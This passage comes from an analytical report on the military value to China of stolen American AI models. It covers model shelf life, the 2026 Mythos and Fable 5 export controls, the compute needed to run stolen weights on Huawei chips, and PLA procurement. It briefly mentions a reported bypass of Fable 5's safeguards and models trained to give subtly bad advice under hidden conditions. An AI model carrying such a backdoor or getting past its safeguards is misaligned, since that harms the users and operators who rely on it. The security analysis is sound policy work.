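| Internal, when released models lead by three months | 3 + 6 = 9 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| Internal, when released models lead by seven months | 7 + 6 = 13 months | 3 months | 10 months |

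A model stolen later stays useful for less time. If spies copy a released model two months after it comes out, a seven-month lead has shrunk to five, and the PLA gets two useful months instead of four. Units that can adopt the model faster get more use from it. A hacking unit that already runs a similar Chinese model might need only a month to switch, and would then have two useful months even with a three-month lead.

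A stolen model may still benefit the thief after its shelf life ends, depending on how the thief used it. A spy agency that used the model for four months to break into foreign networks keeps the documents it took, while a headquarters that used it to translate reports has no lasting advantage. Shelf life therefore measures how long the model keeps adding to the thief's advantage, but doesn't measure the size of that advantage.

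Spies with lasting access to an American company's systems could also steal its later models. If each stolen model stayed ahead of Chinese models for six months, a theft every six months would keep the PLA ahead of them for as long as the company didn't notice.

### The argument that internal models matter most

The Cipher Brief's 2025 opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* called the theft of internal models "the real risk to U.S. national interests". These internal models were future public releases still in testing and specialised models that companies use for their own AI research. Both were likely to be unusually good at software engineering, science and making decisions without supervision. Chinese developers could also distil a stolen internal model into smaller, cheaper ones to get round some of the limits that American chip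 controls impose.

The article cited estimates that China was seven to ten months behind. If a stolen model takes three months to put to use, a released model would then stay useful for four to seven months, so on those figures stealing one was already worthwhile. The case for singling out internal models has become stronger since then. At the low end of today's range of estimates, a released model gives no advantage by the time a thief can use it, so the thief has to steal an unreleased one.

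A later article on the same site seems to contradict this by calling a lead of a few months militarily meaningless. The two differ mainly over how long armed forces take to adopt a model. If the PLA needed two years, none of the models in the table would have any useful life left by the time it adopted them, and guarding the internal ones would protect little of direct military use.

The 2025 article also warned that Chinese hackers might come to know more about America's internal models than American officials did. An executive order of June 2026 partly addresses this. It set up a voluntary framework under which developers can show the government a frontier model up to 30 days before release, according to S&P Global (2026). If a model exists for six months before release, officials who rely on the framework will not see it for the first five.

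### How far ahead internal models are

Some outside observers guess six months, without much confidence. AI companies announce what they release, but the public has no systematic comparison of released and internal models for late 2026.

The clearest dates come from Anthropic. It announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, for selected users only, and released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, to everyone on June 9, about two months later. An internal model two months ahead of the released ones would stay useful for two months at the low end of today's range and six at the high end, instead of six and ten.

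Nine weeks could be too short or too long as a general estimate. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for longer than nine weeks before releasing it, since Fortune reported on the model before it was announced, after a security lapse exposed some details. But Anthropic held it back because of its unusual hacking ability, and a developer without that concern might release a model sooner.

An internal model may also be far ahead in one skill and ordinary in others. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that outside estimates put Mythos's general ability about where the existing trend would have predicted. It alarmed people because of its hacking ability. In 2025 an internal OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but it was an experimental system, not a finished product. A thief who took something like that would have a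 model that was very good at mathematics but needed perhaps months of extra work before a military staff could use it.

### Mythos and the export controls of June 2026

Anthropic's Mythos is the closest thing to a real case of a foreign power obtaining an unreleased American model, though nobody has shown that one did. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software before hackers had anything similar. It argues that this "only buys time" because Chinese companies had repeatedly matched American models within months.

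They did so again, at least in one respect, when Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. It could also build complete attacks on its own. A thief who copied Mythos Preview the day it was announced and needed three months to put it to use would have had about one month before a Chinese model could do the same. The advantage in hacking as a whole probably lasted longer.

Project Glasswing could have reduced the value of a stolen copy even sooner. Mozilla said in April that it had used Mythos to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). But many organisations take weeks or months to install patches, so a thief could still have used the old flaws against them.

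Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Bloomberg report that a handful of outsiders in a private online chat had been using Mythos since the day it was announced. Anthropic said it was investigating possible unauthorised access through a vendor. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. David Lindner, a security executive, inferred from how easily amateurs had gained access that "it's already been breached by China", but offered no evidence of a Chinese breach. The reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights.

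On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned both models off for everyone.

In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, published by Semafor the next day, Albergotti (2026) reported that officials had acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The claim came from one unnamed person. Albergotti did not know which group it was, how it had gained access or how the White House had found out. The White House did not immediately respond, and Anthropic said that officials had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the controls. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese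 access* (2026) treated the report as unconfirmed, and no official appears to have confirmed it publicly since.

People involved gave several other reasons for the order:

- David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the government had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it.
- Lutnick's letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters story, Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).
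- White House officials told the Washington Post that they had considered controls for weeks, after finding a South Korean telecom company with suspected ties to China among the organisations that had Mythos. Kim (2026), in *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*, adds that Anthropic promptly withdrew the company's access.
- Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order followed "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

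These explanations are compatible, and the South Korean company may be the China-linked group in Semafor's report. If so, the suspected access was through an account that Anthropic had granted and could close. South Korea's three big telecom operators all denied any connection with the controls, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*.

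Lutnick's letter is the closest the government came to publicly judging that these models would help a foreign military, and it contained little analysis. A Harvard Law Review essay notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published a letter asking the Commerce Department for the "factual basis" of its finding. Officials did not publicly compare the models with what Chinese or Russian services already had, so their finding does not show how much the models would add to those services' capabilities.

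Anthropic made such a comparison in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), where it wrote that the bypass had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models such as GPT-5.5 could also find. That is a good argument about a user who gets past one safeguard, but it does not apply to someone with stolen weights, who could remove all the safeguards.

The shutdown cut off every user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, including any Chinese users. This made sense as a response to unwanted access but would have been useless against stolen weights. Export control experts questioned whether the order was legal, because customers use these models remotely and the company does not normally export anything. The controls did not last long. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported that the government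 let some "trusted" American firms use Mythos again in late June. Fable 5 was back worldwide by July 1.

### Using a stolen model to build the next one

The main exception to a stolen model's short useful life is a model that speeds up the thief's own AI research. Chinese developers could use it to write code, design experiments and produce training data, and then build better models of their own. They would still benefit from the theft after the stolen model was out of date. The Cipher Brief's 2025 article warned that China could reach lasting parity with the United States in this way, and Aschenbrenner had made a similar argument about models that can do AI research by themselves.

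The gain depends on how much more the stolen model speeds up research than the domestic model already does, and on how many chips the thief has for experiments. Suppose a Chinese developer is running a stolen model that it would take six more months to match at its present pace, and its own model already makes its research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. The table shows how long it would take to catch up with the stolen model's help. The last column assumes that running the stolen model takes up a fifth of the chips the developer needs for experiments, and that research slows in proportion.

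| Research speed with the stolen model | Time to match it, with chips to spare | Time to match it, with a fifth of the chips taken up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the speed with no AI | 4.5 months | 5.6 months |
| 4 times the speed with no AI | 2.3 months | 2.8 months |

The developer saves nearly four months in the best case and about 11 days in the worst. The domestic model catches up faster, so the stolen one becomes redundant sooner, but the time saved carries over to later Chinese models.

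The speeds of two and four match rough estimates of researchers' productivity that METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found for recent American models. The estimate of four comes from Anthropic's own report on Mythos Preview. METR notes that both estimates came with advice to treat them with great caution. Anthropic also said that Mythos had raised the amount of code its staff completed eightfold, but completing more code does not necessarily mean doing more research. Four of the 18 people Anthropic surveyed thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it.

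After Mythos Preview appeared, Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. Even if researchers write code faster, their experiments still need chips and time to run. The models have improved since both assessments, so one stolen now would probably help researchers more.

AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 about very rapid AI progress, includes a *Security Forecast* by Romeo Dean. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* as an example of a quantitative approach to valuing thefts, but chose not to attempt one themselves. Any such forecast has to assume how much the stolen model speeds up research and how much a chip shortage slows the thief. As the table shows, modest changes in those assumptions can reduce a gain of months to one of days. The American company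 also has the model, usually with more chips and an earlier start, so a thief can be months ahead of where it would have been without the theft and still fall further behind the company.

### Stolen methods

Methods can stay useful for longer than weights. A July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues covers what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. They write that stealing these "could compress years of AI progress for adversaries". A thief can use stolen weights at once, but a better training method improves every model the thief builds afterwards. One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who stole the technique before it was published would not have gained a model, but could have made each of their own models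 much easier to use.

According to the report, some methods are valuable for only weeks before someone else discovers them, while others could give an advantage for years. A stolen method is useful only to a thief with enough chips, data and engineers to apply it. China has many such engineers, which makes it a more dangerous thief than most but also more likely to discover the same method itself.

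Judging by the report's figures, "years" seems too high for China. Like Aschenbrenner, the report puts the yearly gain from better methods at about threefold, while the computing power used for the leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Together they multiply effective computing power by 15 a year. A developer that stole a year's worth of methods would triple its effective computing power, which the leaders do in just under five months. To gain two years on the leaders through methods alone, it would have to steal about five years' worth, and Chinese companies are far less than five years behind.

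This calculation uses averages, and a single secret breakthrough could be worth much more. It also measures only efficiency, but some methods give models new skills. "Years" may be right for an adversary that starts much further behind than China, if it has the chips. RAND relied mostly on a literature review and 20 experts it consulted about security, and it did not estimate the effect of any particular theft, so its evidence does not settle the matter.

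Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone who has a model's weights can work out some of the techniques behind it. A Chinese laboratory could apply those techniques to its next model, even if better models had overtaken the stolen one before the PLA was ready to use it.

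## Running a stolen model and putting it to military use

China probably has enough chips to run hundreds or thousands of copies of a stolen model. That is far fewer than American companies could run, but it would cover most military uses. The harder part is likely to be absorption, which means fitting the model into an armed force's data, software, procedures and command so that it changes results.

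### Why running a model takes more computing than it did

In the 2024 podcast interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo called the computing needed to run stolen weights "negligible" and said the thief's other needs, such as some understanding of machine learning, were "fairly small potatoes" next to the effort of training the model. That was reasonable for the chatbots of the time. At half a cent per thousand tokens, a 500-token answer cost a quarter of a cent.

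Most of those chatbots answered immediately. Reasoning models such as R1 can write thousands of tokens of reasoning first, and they usually do better when they write more. Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves using other software, also need extra computation because before each step they have to process everything that has happened so far.

An agent that takes 200 steps and writes 1,000 tokens at each one would write 200,000 tokens, 400 times as many as the chatbot's short answer. If it also processes 98,400 tokens of earlier material before each step, that adds nearly 20 million more. At the 2024 price the task would cost about $99, and 10,000 such tasks a day would cost about $1 million.

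Developers reduce this cost by storing the results of earlier calculations in a cache, so the chips process only what is new. The figure of 98,400 tokens is the average input that DeepSeek reported for its V4.1 Flash service, according to *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报). The cache covered 97.2 percent of that input. At that rate, and counting stored text as free, the agent's task would cost about $4 and the 10,000 tasks about $38,000 a day.

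A thief who copies only the weights does not get the software that makes this saving possible. DeepSeek published much of its own software in December 2026 but withheld some components of the full service, including parts of the system that shares a cache between machines. Chinese AI companies have such software for their own models but would have to adapt it to a stolen one.

Long texts also take more computation because, in the standard design, a model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, describes a way of compressing the earlier text. At a length of a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27 percent as much computation per token as DeepSeek's previous model, and 10 percent as much memory for the earlier text. A stolen American model might be more or less efficient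 than this, and the thief could do little to change that without redesigning it.

### The chips needed for one copy

The sizes of the best American models are secret, but DeepSeek (2026) has published the size of V4 Pro. It has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token. All the weights must be in the chips' memory, because the next token may need a different selection, so running the model takes at least enough chips to hold them all.

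If each weight takes up one byte, the calculation for chips with 128 gigabytes of memory is:

1.6 trillion weights × 1 byte = 1,600 gigabytes

1,600 ÷ 128 = 12.5, so at least 13 chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes two chips with that much memory, the Ascend 910C and the Ascend 950PR. Thirteen of either chip would leave only 64 gigabytes for users' text, which long documents from many users would soon fill. Sixteen would leave 448 gigabytes, which is more practical.

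The real V4 Pro takes up less space than in this example because DeepSeek stores most of its weights in half a byte each. The table shows how the minimum changes with model size and storage format.

| Model | Bytes per weight | Memory for the weights | Minimum number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, 284 billion weights | 1 | 284 GB | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, if every weight took half a byte | 0.5 | 800 GB | 7 |
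| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 | 1,600 GB | 13 |
| Invented model, 5 trillion weights | 1 | 5,000 GB | 40 |

A large stolen model can be the wrong choice when chips are scarce. In the earlier radar example, the domestic model identified 50 percent of ships and the stolen one 60 percent. Suppose the stolen model needs three times as many chips per report, so the navy's computers can process 900 reports a day with the domestic model or 300 with the stolen one. If 900 reports come in each day, the domestic model gets 450 right and the stolen one 180. If only 300 come in, the stolen model still gets 180 right, while the domestic one gets 150.

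DeepSeek's own results suggest that a small model can close some of the gap with a larger one by working for longer. V4 Flash did about as well as V4 Pro on reasoning tests when it could write more before answering, but it still trailed on the most complex agent tasks. A stolen model is therefore most likely to justify the chips it uses on hard problems that don't come up often.

### How many copies China could run

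Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so its output is equivalent in computing power to 23 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022), compared with 880,000 for Huawei's. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the difference in total computing power at roughly 25 times. The real difference is probably larger because Huawei's software uses its chips less efficiently.

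Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. It has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign supplies, and with Chinese-made memory alone its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Half the chips it makes in 2026 will be 950PRs, which probably use a slower, more plentiful type of memory. This memory is adequate for processing a long document, but it slows the model when it writes its answer, because the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for every token. The slowdown is a greater handicap for reasoning models and agents because they write a great deal.

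The best public estimate of the computing power at a single Chinese site comes from Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They used satellite images of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, to count and measure the cooling units, and from these estimated how much electricity the buildings could use. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site had about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

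Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China. The largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Chinese site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, still a small fraction of what Colossus 2 has today.

Even so, these are large numbers for a military. At 16 chips per copy, the 910Cs at Horinger could hold about 6,500 copies of a model the size of V4 Pro. One percent of Huawei's output for 2026 would be 15,000 chips, enough for more than 900 copies. Each copy can work on many requests at once. Assuming each could run 50 agents, a figure that would depend heavily on the task, those 15,000 chips would run about 47,000 agents around the clock.

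Besides Huawei's chips, Chinese companies have Nvidia chips, some bought legally and some smuggled, and they rent computing abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade site's account of a South China Morning Post report, puts the rented foreign computing at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, more than Huawei's whole output for the year. A Chinese intelligence service would be unlikely to put stolen weights on a foreign company's servers, but Chinese companies could move civilian work abroad and leave more chips at home for the state.

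The United States could still run many more copies of the same model. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Greenblatt's argument that chips would decide the gap between two countries with the same weights depends on such a difference in computing power. The difference matters most for work that can use almost any amount of computing, such as AI research.

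### Getting the model to run on Chinese chips

An American model comes with no software for Huawei's Ascend chips. Most programs for running large models were written for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports that engineers working with Ascend chips had to spend a long time adapting such programs and saw slow returns.

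DeepSeek has removed part of this obstacle. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, it designed V4 to run well on Ascend chips, reportedly at Beijing's direction, although American officials say it trained the model on smuggled Nvidia chips. DeepSeek has also published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). By DeepSeek's figures, this service performs well, with half of users' requests getting a first token within 277 milliseconds and each answer then arriving at about 138 tokens a second.

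These results show that Huawei's chips can serve a strong model to large numbers of users, but a stolen model might not run as well from the first day. DeepSeek tuned this code for a model whose layout it had chosen itself. A good Chinese team might need weeks or a few months to redo some of that work for a model with a different layout, which would leave less time to use the model before it became outdated.

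Retraining a large model takes more chips and different software than running one, and Chinese researchers have made progress on that too. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models on a Huawei supercomputer, in which all of their weights were adjusted. A military that wanted to retrain a stolen model of similar size on its own secret data could build on that work.

### Whether chips would limit the PLA

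Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told Reuters in 2025 that China "has more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications" (investigation carried by The Jerusalem Post). Nvidia wants permission to sell more chips to China, so it had a reason to play down their military importance. But the arithmetic supports his claim for office work. On the assumptions above, about 1 percent of one year's Huawei chip production would give nearly 50,000 analysts an agent each.

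Individual units can be short of chips even if the country has plenty. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree". *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick (April 2026), describes a PLA laboratory's request for sixteen H100s, chips that American rules bar from export to China. The laboratory wanted them for research on how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, using the language models DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B.

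Those models have 70 billion and 32 billion weights, so at one byte per weight either would fit on a single H100. DeepSeek-70B is probably a small version of R1 that DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama. When the laboratory made its request in May 2025, anyone could download the full R1, which is nearly ten times as large as DeepSeek-70B and considerably better. A stolen American model would have done little for the laboratory, since it was not using the best model available for free.

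Chips would matter more for AI research and for large hacking campaigns, which might run thousands of agents for weeks against many targets. In a war, Beijing could take computing power from civilian companies, but military staff would then depend on large data centres that are easy to find, and an enemy would attack the communications linking them to the front.

A small platform such as a drone can't carry 13 data-centre chips, and it can't rely on a connection to a distant server when the enemy is jamming its radio. It needs a model small enough to run on board, and the stolen model could help only in training that smaller one.

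### What PLA procurement shows

The PLA publishes notices for many of its smaller purchases, and these are the best public evidence of how it uses language models. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET report by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted AI for a wide range of tasks, including predicting political unrest from news reports, combining data from different sensors and controlling more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

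Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. CSET took this as a sign of experiments and prototypes. The deadlines roughly match the three months that the earlier examples allowed for putting a stolen model to use, but they don't include the time it takes to get an army to use a prototype. If the PLA needed six months, a released model stolen with a seven-month lead would give it only one month of advantage.

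McFaul and Bresnick's later article identifies requests for systems built on language models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and other Chinese companies. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province asked for a hacker training ground that could work with DeepSeek and other models and perform "intelligent attack". In August another unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translating, extracting key information, drafting documents, analysing flight paths and comparing images. Others wanted DeepSeek for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles and for propaganda.

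The two 2025 counts of DeepSeek tenders are not fully independent, because the Jamestown Foundation gave Reuters its findings before publishing them. Jamestown's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of tenders in six months. Reuters saw a dozen that year, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. It could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen.

| Study | Notices | What it found about language models | Main limit |
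|---|---|---|---|
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 AI-related requests, 2023–2024 | Interest across many military tasks | No count by task or type of AI |
| McFaul and Bresnick | Thousands of AI-related documents over three years | Requests for several Chinese companies' models | Examples, with no total |
| Jamestown Foundation | Six months of 2025 | Dozens of DeepSeek tenders | Only what the PLA made public |
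| Reuters | Tenders from 2025 | A dozen for DeepSeek, one for Qwen | Small sample |

The dozens of tenders that mention DeepSeek are a tiny share of the notices on the PLA's platform. Jamestown says the platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months. If "dozens" means 60, DeepSeek appeared in about one notice in 75,000. But this understates how much the PLA uses DeepSeek, because a unit with a computer and a capable engineer can download and install the model without buying anything.

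A tender also shows what a unit wanted, not what it received or whether the product worked. CSET saw only unclassified documents, many of them aimed at companies that had never worked for the PLA. The documents have since gone offline, and CSET withheld references to individual ones, so outsiders can't easily check its examples. The PLA would keep any contract to install a stolen American model secret, so the absence of such a tender isn't evidence that it doesn't have one.

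Claims about results are weaker still. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The claimed speed is more than 200 scenarios a second, so a conventional simulation program probably did most of the assessment. The comparison also measures only speed, not the quality of the resulting plans.

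The notices do establish that the PLA was trying out Chinese language models for real military tasks by 2025. In practice, it has a domestic alternative to a stolen American model and has begun to learn how to use Chinese models.

### Why the PLA might prefer a Chinese model

Chinese military units can buy Chinese models from companies that also support them. Jamestown found that private companies had won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools. One of the biggest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which sells computers built mainly around Huawei chips and has clearance for secret projects. If the system fails, the unit that bought it can call the company. A stolen model has no such supplier, so the intelligence service that took it would have to find engineers, get them clearance to work on it and keep them available.

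Chinese policy also favours Chinese technology. Many of the documents that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed required it, and officials speak of "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign AI. An officer would find it awkward to justify an openly American model to superiors.

The PLA's demand for American chips suggests that it sets such rules aside when the foreign product is better. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. Reuters counted 35 patent applications over two years in which researchers at military-linked universities cited Nvidia's A100 chip, compared with 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend. Patents describe research, often done with equipment bought years earlier, so they are weak evidence of what combat units will use. A Chinese company could also use a stolen model to train its own and sell the result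 to the PLA as a domestic product.

A more serious worry is that a stolen model could have harmful behaviour hidden in it. PLA analysts already fear that an enemy could manipulate DeepSeek because parts of it are public, according to Jamestown, and some want several layers of checks before the armed forces rely on it. An American model would be harder to trust, because its developer or an American agency could have trained it to give subtly bad advice in particular circumstances, or let spies take a doctored copy. Tests can find such behaviour but can't rule it out. The risk matters much more for a system that recommends targets than for one that translates newspapers.

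Changing models also takes time and work. Engineers have to repeat any training on military data, test the new model and correct the programs around it, and officers have to learn its mistakes. Suppose the radar analysts handle 1,000 reports a month, and the stolen model would get 100 more of them right each month for four months before a better Chinese model replaced it. That is a gain of 400 correct answers. If installing it left the analysts without AI for half a month, their accuracy on 500 reports would fall from 50 percent to 20 percent, a loss of 150. The theft would still be worthwhile, but a month and a half without AI would lose 450 correct answers, more than the stolen model added.

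Secrecy is another reason to limit how many units use the stolen model. The more units have it, the more likely American intelligence is to hear of it, and the American company would then look for the spies who took it. An intelligence service that hoped to steal the next model as well might restrict this one to a few trusted teams.

These reasons would matter least to a hacking unit, which is small and secretive, already employs good engineers, and can see whether an attack has worked. They would matter most to a large headquarters, where many officers have to trust the system and may not find out how well it works until there is a war.

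### Whether stolen weights are like stolen weapon designs

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that stealing a modern weapon's design does not let a country build an equal weapon. They dispute the common view that latecomers can catch up cheaply by copying the leaders, and that hacking and global trade have made this easier.

Their reason is that weapons have become far more complex since the 19th century. A stealth fighter has a vast number of parts that must work together at extreme temperatures and speeds, and a small error in one can cause a failure elsewhere. Engineers learn to prevent such failures through years of trial and error. Much of what they know is tacit, meaning they can use it but have not written it down and perhaps could not. This knowledge is also spread among many teams and suppliers, so a thief cannot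 get all of it from a set of drawings. To use the drawings, a country needs an industry that is already nearly as advanced as the leader's.

Gilli and Gilli compare Germany's effort to match a British battleship with China's effort to match an American stealth fighter. Britain launched HMS Dreadnought in 1906, and Germany had comparable ships within a few years despite British secrecy. German companies already made good guns, armour and engines, and the skills they needed for the new ships were not very different. China had much more help with its J-20 fighter, including large-scale hacking of American defence companies, but it struggled to match the American F-22. Early J-20s flew with Russian engines because China could not yet make good enough engines itself.

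The central part of this argument does not apply to model weights, because they are already a finished product. The developer's engineers used their tacit knowledge to choose the data and guide the training, and the weights contain the results. Stealing them would be most like stealing a working F-22 and being able to make perfect copies of it at almost no cost.

The argument does apply to building the next model, because a thief can't learn from the weights alone how to train a better one. But China is in a better position here than it was with jet engines for the J-20, because its AI companies train models only a few months behind the American ones. Its position is closer to Germany's in 1906. Those companies' engineers could also get a stolen model running on Chinese chips.

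Tacit knowledge matters most in using the model. An air force given F-22s would still need pilots, mechanics and tactics. Staff officers with a stolen model would likewise need to know which questions it answers well, when to check its work and how far to rely on it under pressure. Neither the American developer nor a spy could supply this knowledge, because nobody in the United States has used the model with the PLA's data and command system. Horowitz's point that organisations have to adapt before AI gives them military power is about this kind of knowledge.

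The PLA may find it harder than most militaries to develop the skill to recognize a model's bad answers. According to Probasco and colleagues, it sees AI that advises commanders as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officers. The officers who most need this advice may also be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

Better models could be easier for a military to absorb. Unlike a stolen fighter jet, a model that writes software well can help engineers connect it to old databases and adapt it to unfamiliar chips. But it can't give commanders experience of relying on it in combat.

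The PLA can get much of that experience from Chinese models. A headquarters that had worked with DeepSeek for two years could switch to a stolen American model fairly quickly, but the switch would help only if the stolen model were better than the Chinese one it already used.

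## Which military tasks would gain most

Hacking is the military task where a stolen American model would be most likely to give China an ability it lacks. Writing military software probably comes next. For most other tasks, either Chinese models are already good enough or something other than the model limits the result.

To sort the tasks, an analyst can ask three questions about each:

- Does a better model change the result?
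- Is the best Chinese model still below the ability that the task needs?
- Can the model run where the work happens?

A stolen model adds a lot to a military task only if a better model would improve the results, the military doesn't already have a model that does the job well, and the chips to run it fit where it is needed. A submarine hunt may depend mostly on where a navy has placed its microphones, so a better language model would change little. An office that translates newspapers may already have a Chinese model that does the job well. A missile has no room for the chips.

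### How analysts rank the tasks

In *Red Lines*, Remler expected AI to affect American security soonest through the PLA's hacking campaigns. Among conventional military uses, the slower, analysis-heavy work before and after a strike ranked first. This includes combining intelligence reports, preparing and ranking target lists, tracking supplies and assessing damage. Weapons with onboard computers ranked last because of severe limits on power, speed and communications. The ranking concerns what AI of any origin could do for the PLA, so it is closer to gross value than to net uplift.

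In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that restricted sales of advanced chips to China, the US Bureau of Industry and Security said China was using advanced computing to improve the "speed and accuracy of its military decision making, planning, and logistics". China was also using it, according to the bureau, for autonomous systems that handle electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. The bureau also listed the design and testing of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, the analysis of battlefield effects, and the surveillance of citizens.

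The Bureau of Industry and Security did not rank the uses in its 2022 list, which it wrote with chips and supercomputers in mind. A language model can't replace the physics calculations that a supercomputer does to simulate a nuclear explosion. In the AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, the bureau repeated much of the list but attributed the uses to "advanced AI". It also cited an intelligence assessment that AI models could support "powerful offensive cyber operations". The 2022 list had not mentioned hacking, so officials' expectations had probably changed as language models improved.

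RAND's *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) examines what the PLA's own writers want from AI. It reviews more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 PLA-linked journals and newspapers. Many of the articles were about kill chains, the steps from finding a target to striking it. Logistics also came up often in official PLA media. The researchers expected the PLA to explore other uses as its AI improved, including advice to make up for commanders' shortcomings, psychological operations and hacking.

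Remler puts hacking first, while Wang and colleagues put it among the later uses. Remler looked mainly at what models can do. Wang and colleagues looked at what Chinese officers and academics publish, and the PLA has little reason to publish its hacking plans. The RAND researchers also warn that academic journals may not reflect what the PLA does.

### Benchmark scores and what has happened to them

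Remler relied partly on public tests. SWE-Bench Pro measures how well a model resolves complicated software problems. Terminal-Bench 2.0 measures how well an agent solves software problems by typing commands into a computer. The table also includes CAISI's hacking scores from CyBench.

| Test | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | About 50% for the leading models | More than 55% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
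| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Kimi K2.5 50.8%, GLM-5 56.2% | GPT-5.2 54%, Claude Opus 4.6 65% |
| CyBench | DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking 40% | GPT-5 74% |

Remler's CyBench graphs also include newer models, but many of those scores came from other testers, who used different supporting software and sometimes ran only part of the exercises. These results are harder to compare because better supporting software raises a model's score on the same task. GLM-5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 had no CyBench scores.

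Remler judged the software scores good enough for selective use in intelligence analysis and planning, but not for wider military use. The tests are weak evidence for that judgment, because fixing software and weighing an intelligence report are different skills.

All these scores are now out of date. The hacking data end on April 6, 2026, the day before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and developers in both countries have since released several stronger models. At hacking, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 has very probably matched GPT-5, which is a year older. Remler thought a Chinese system might do this in 2026.

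American models have also improved, and harder tests such as PortBench now show much wider gaps than the five to nine points in the table's software scores. A Chinese model that matches last year's American models can still be well behind this year's.

### Cyber operations

A better model can change the result of a hacking operation, and hackers can run a large model because they work in offices connected to data centres.

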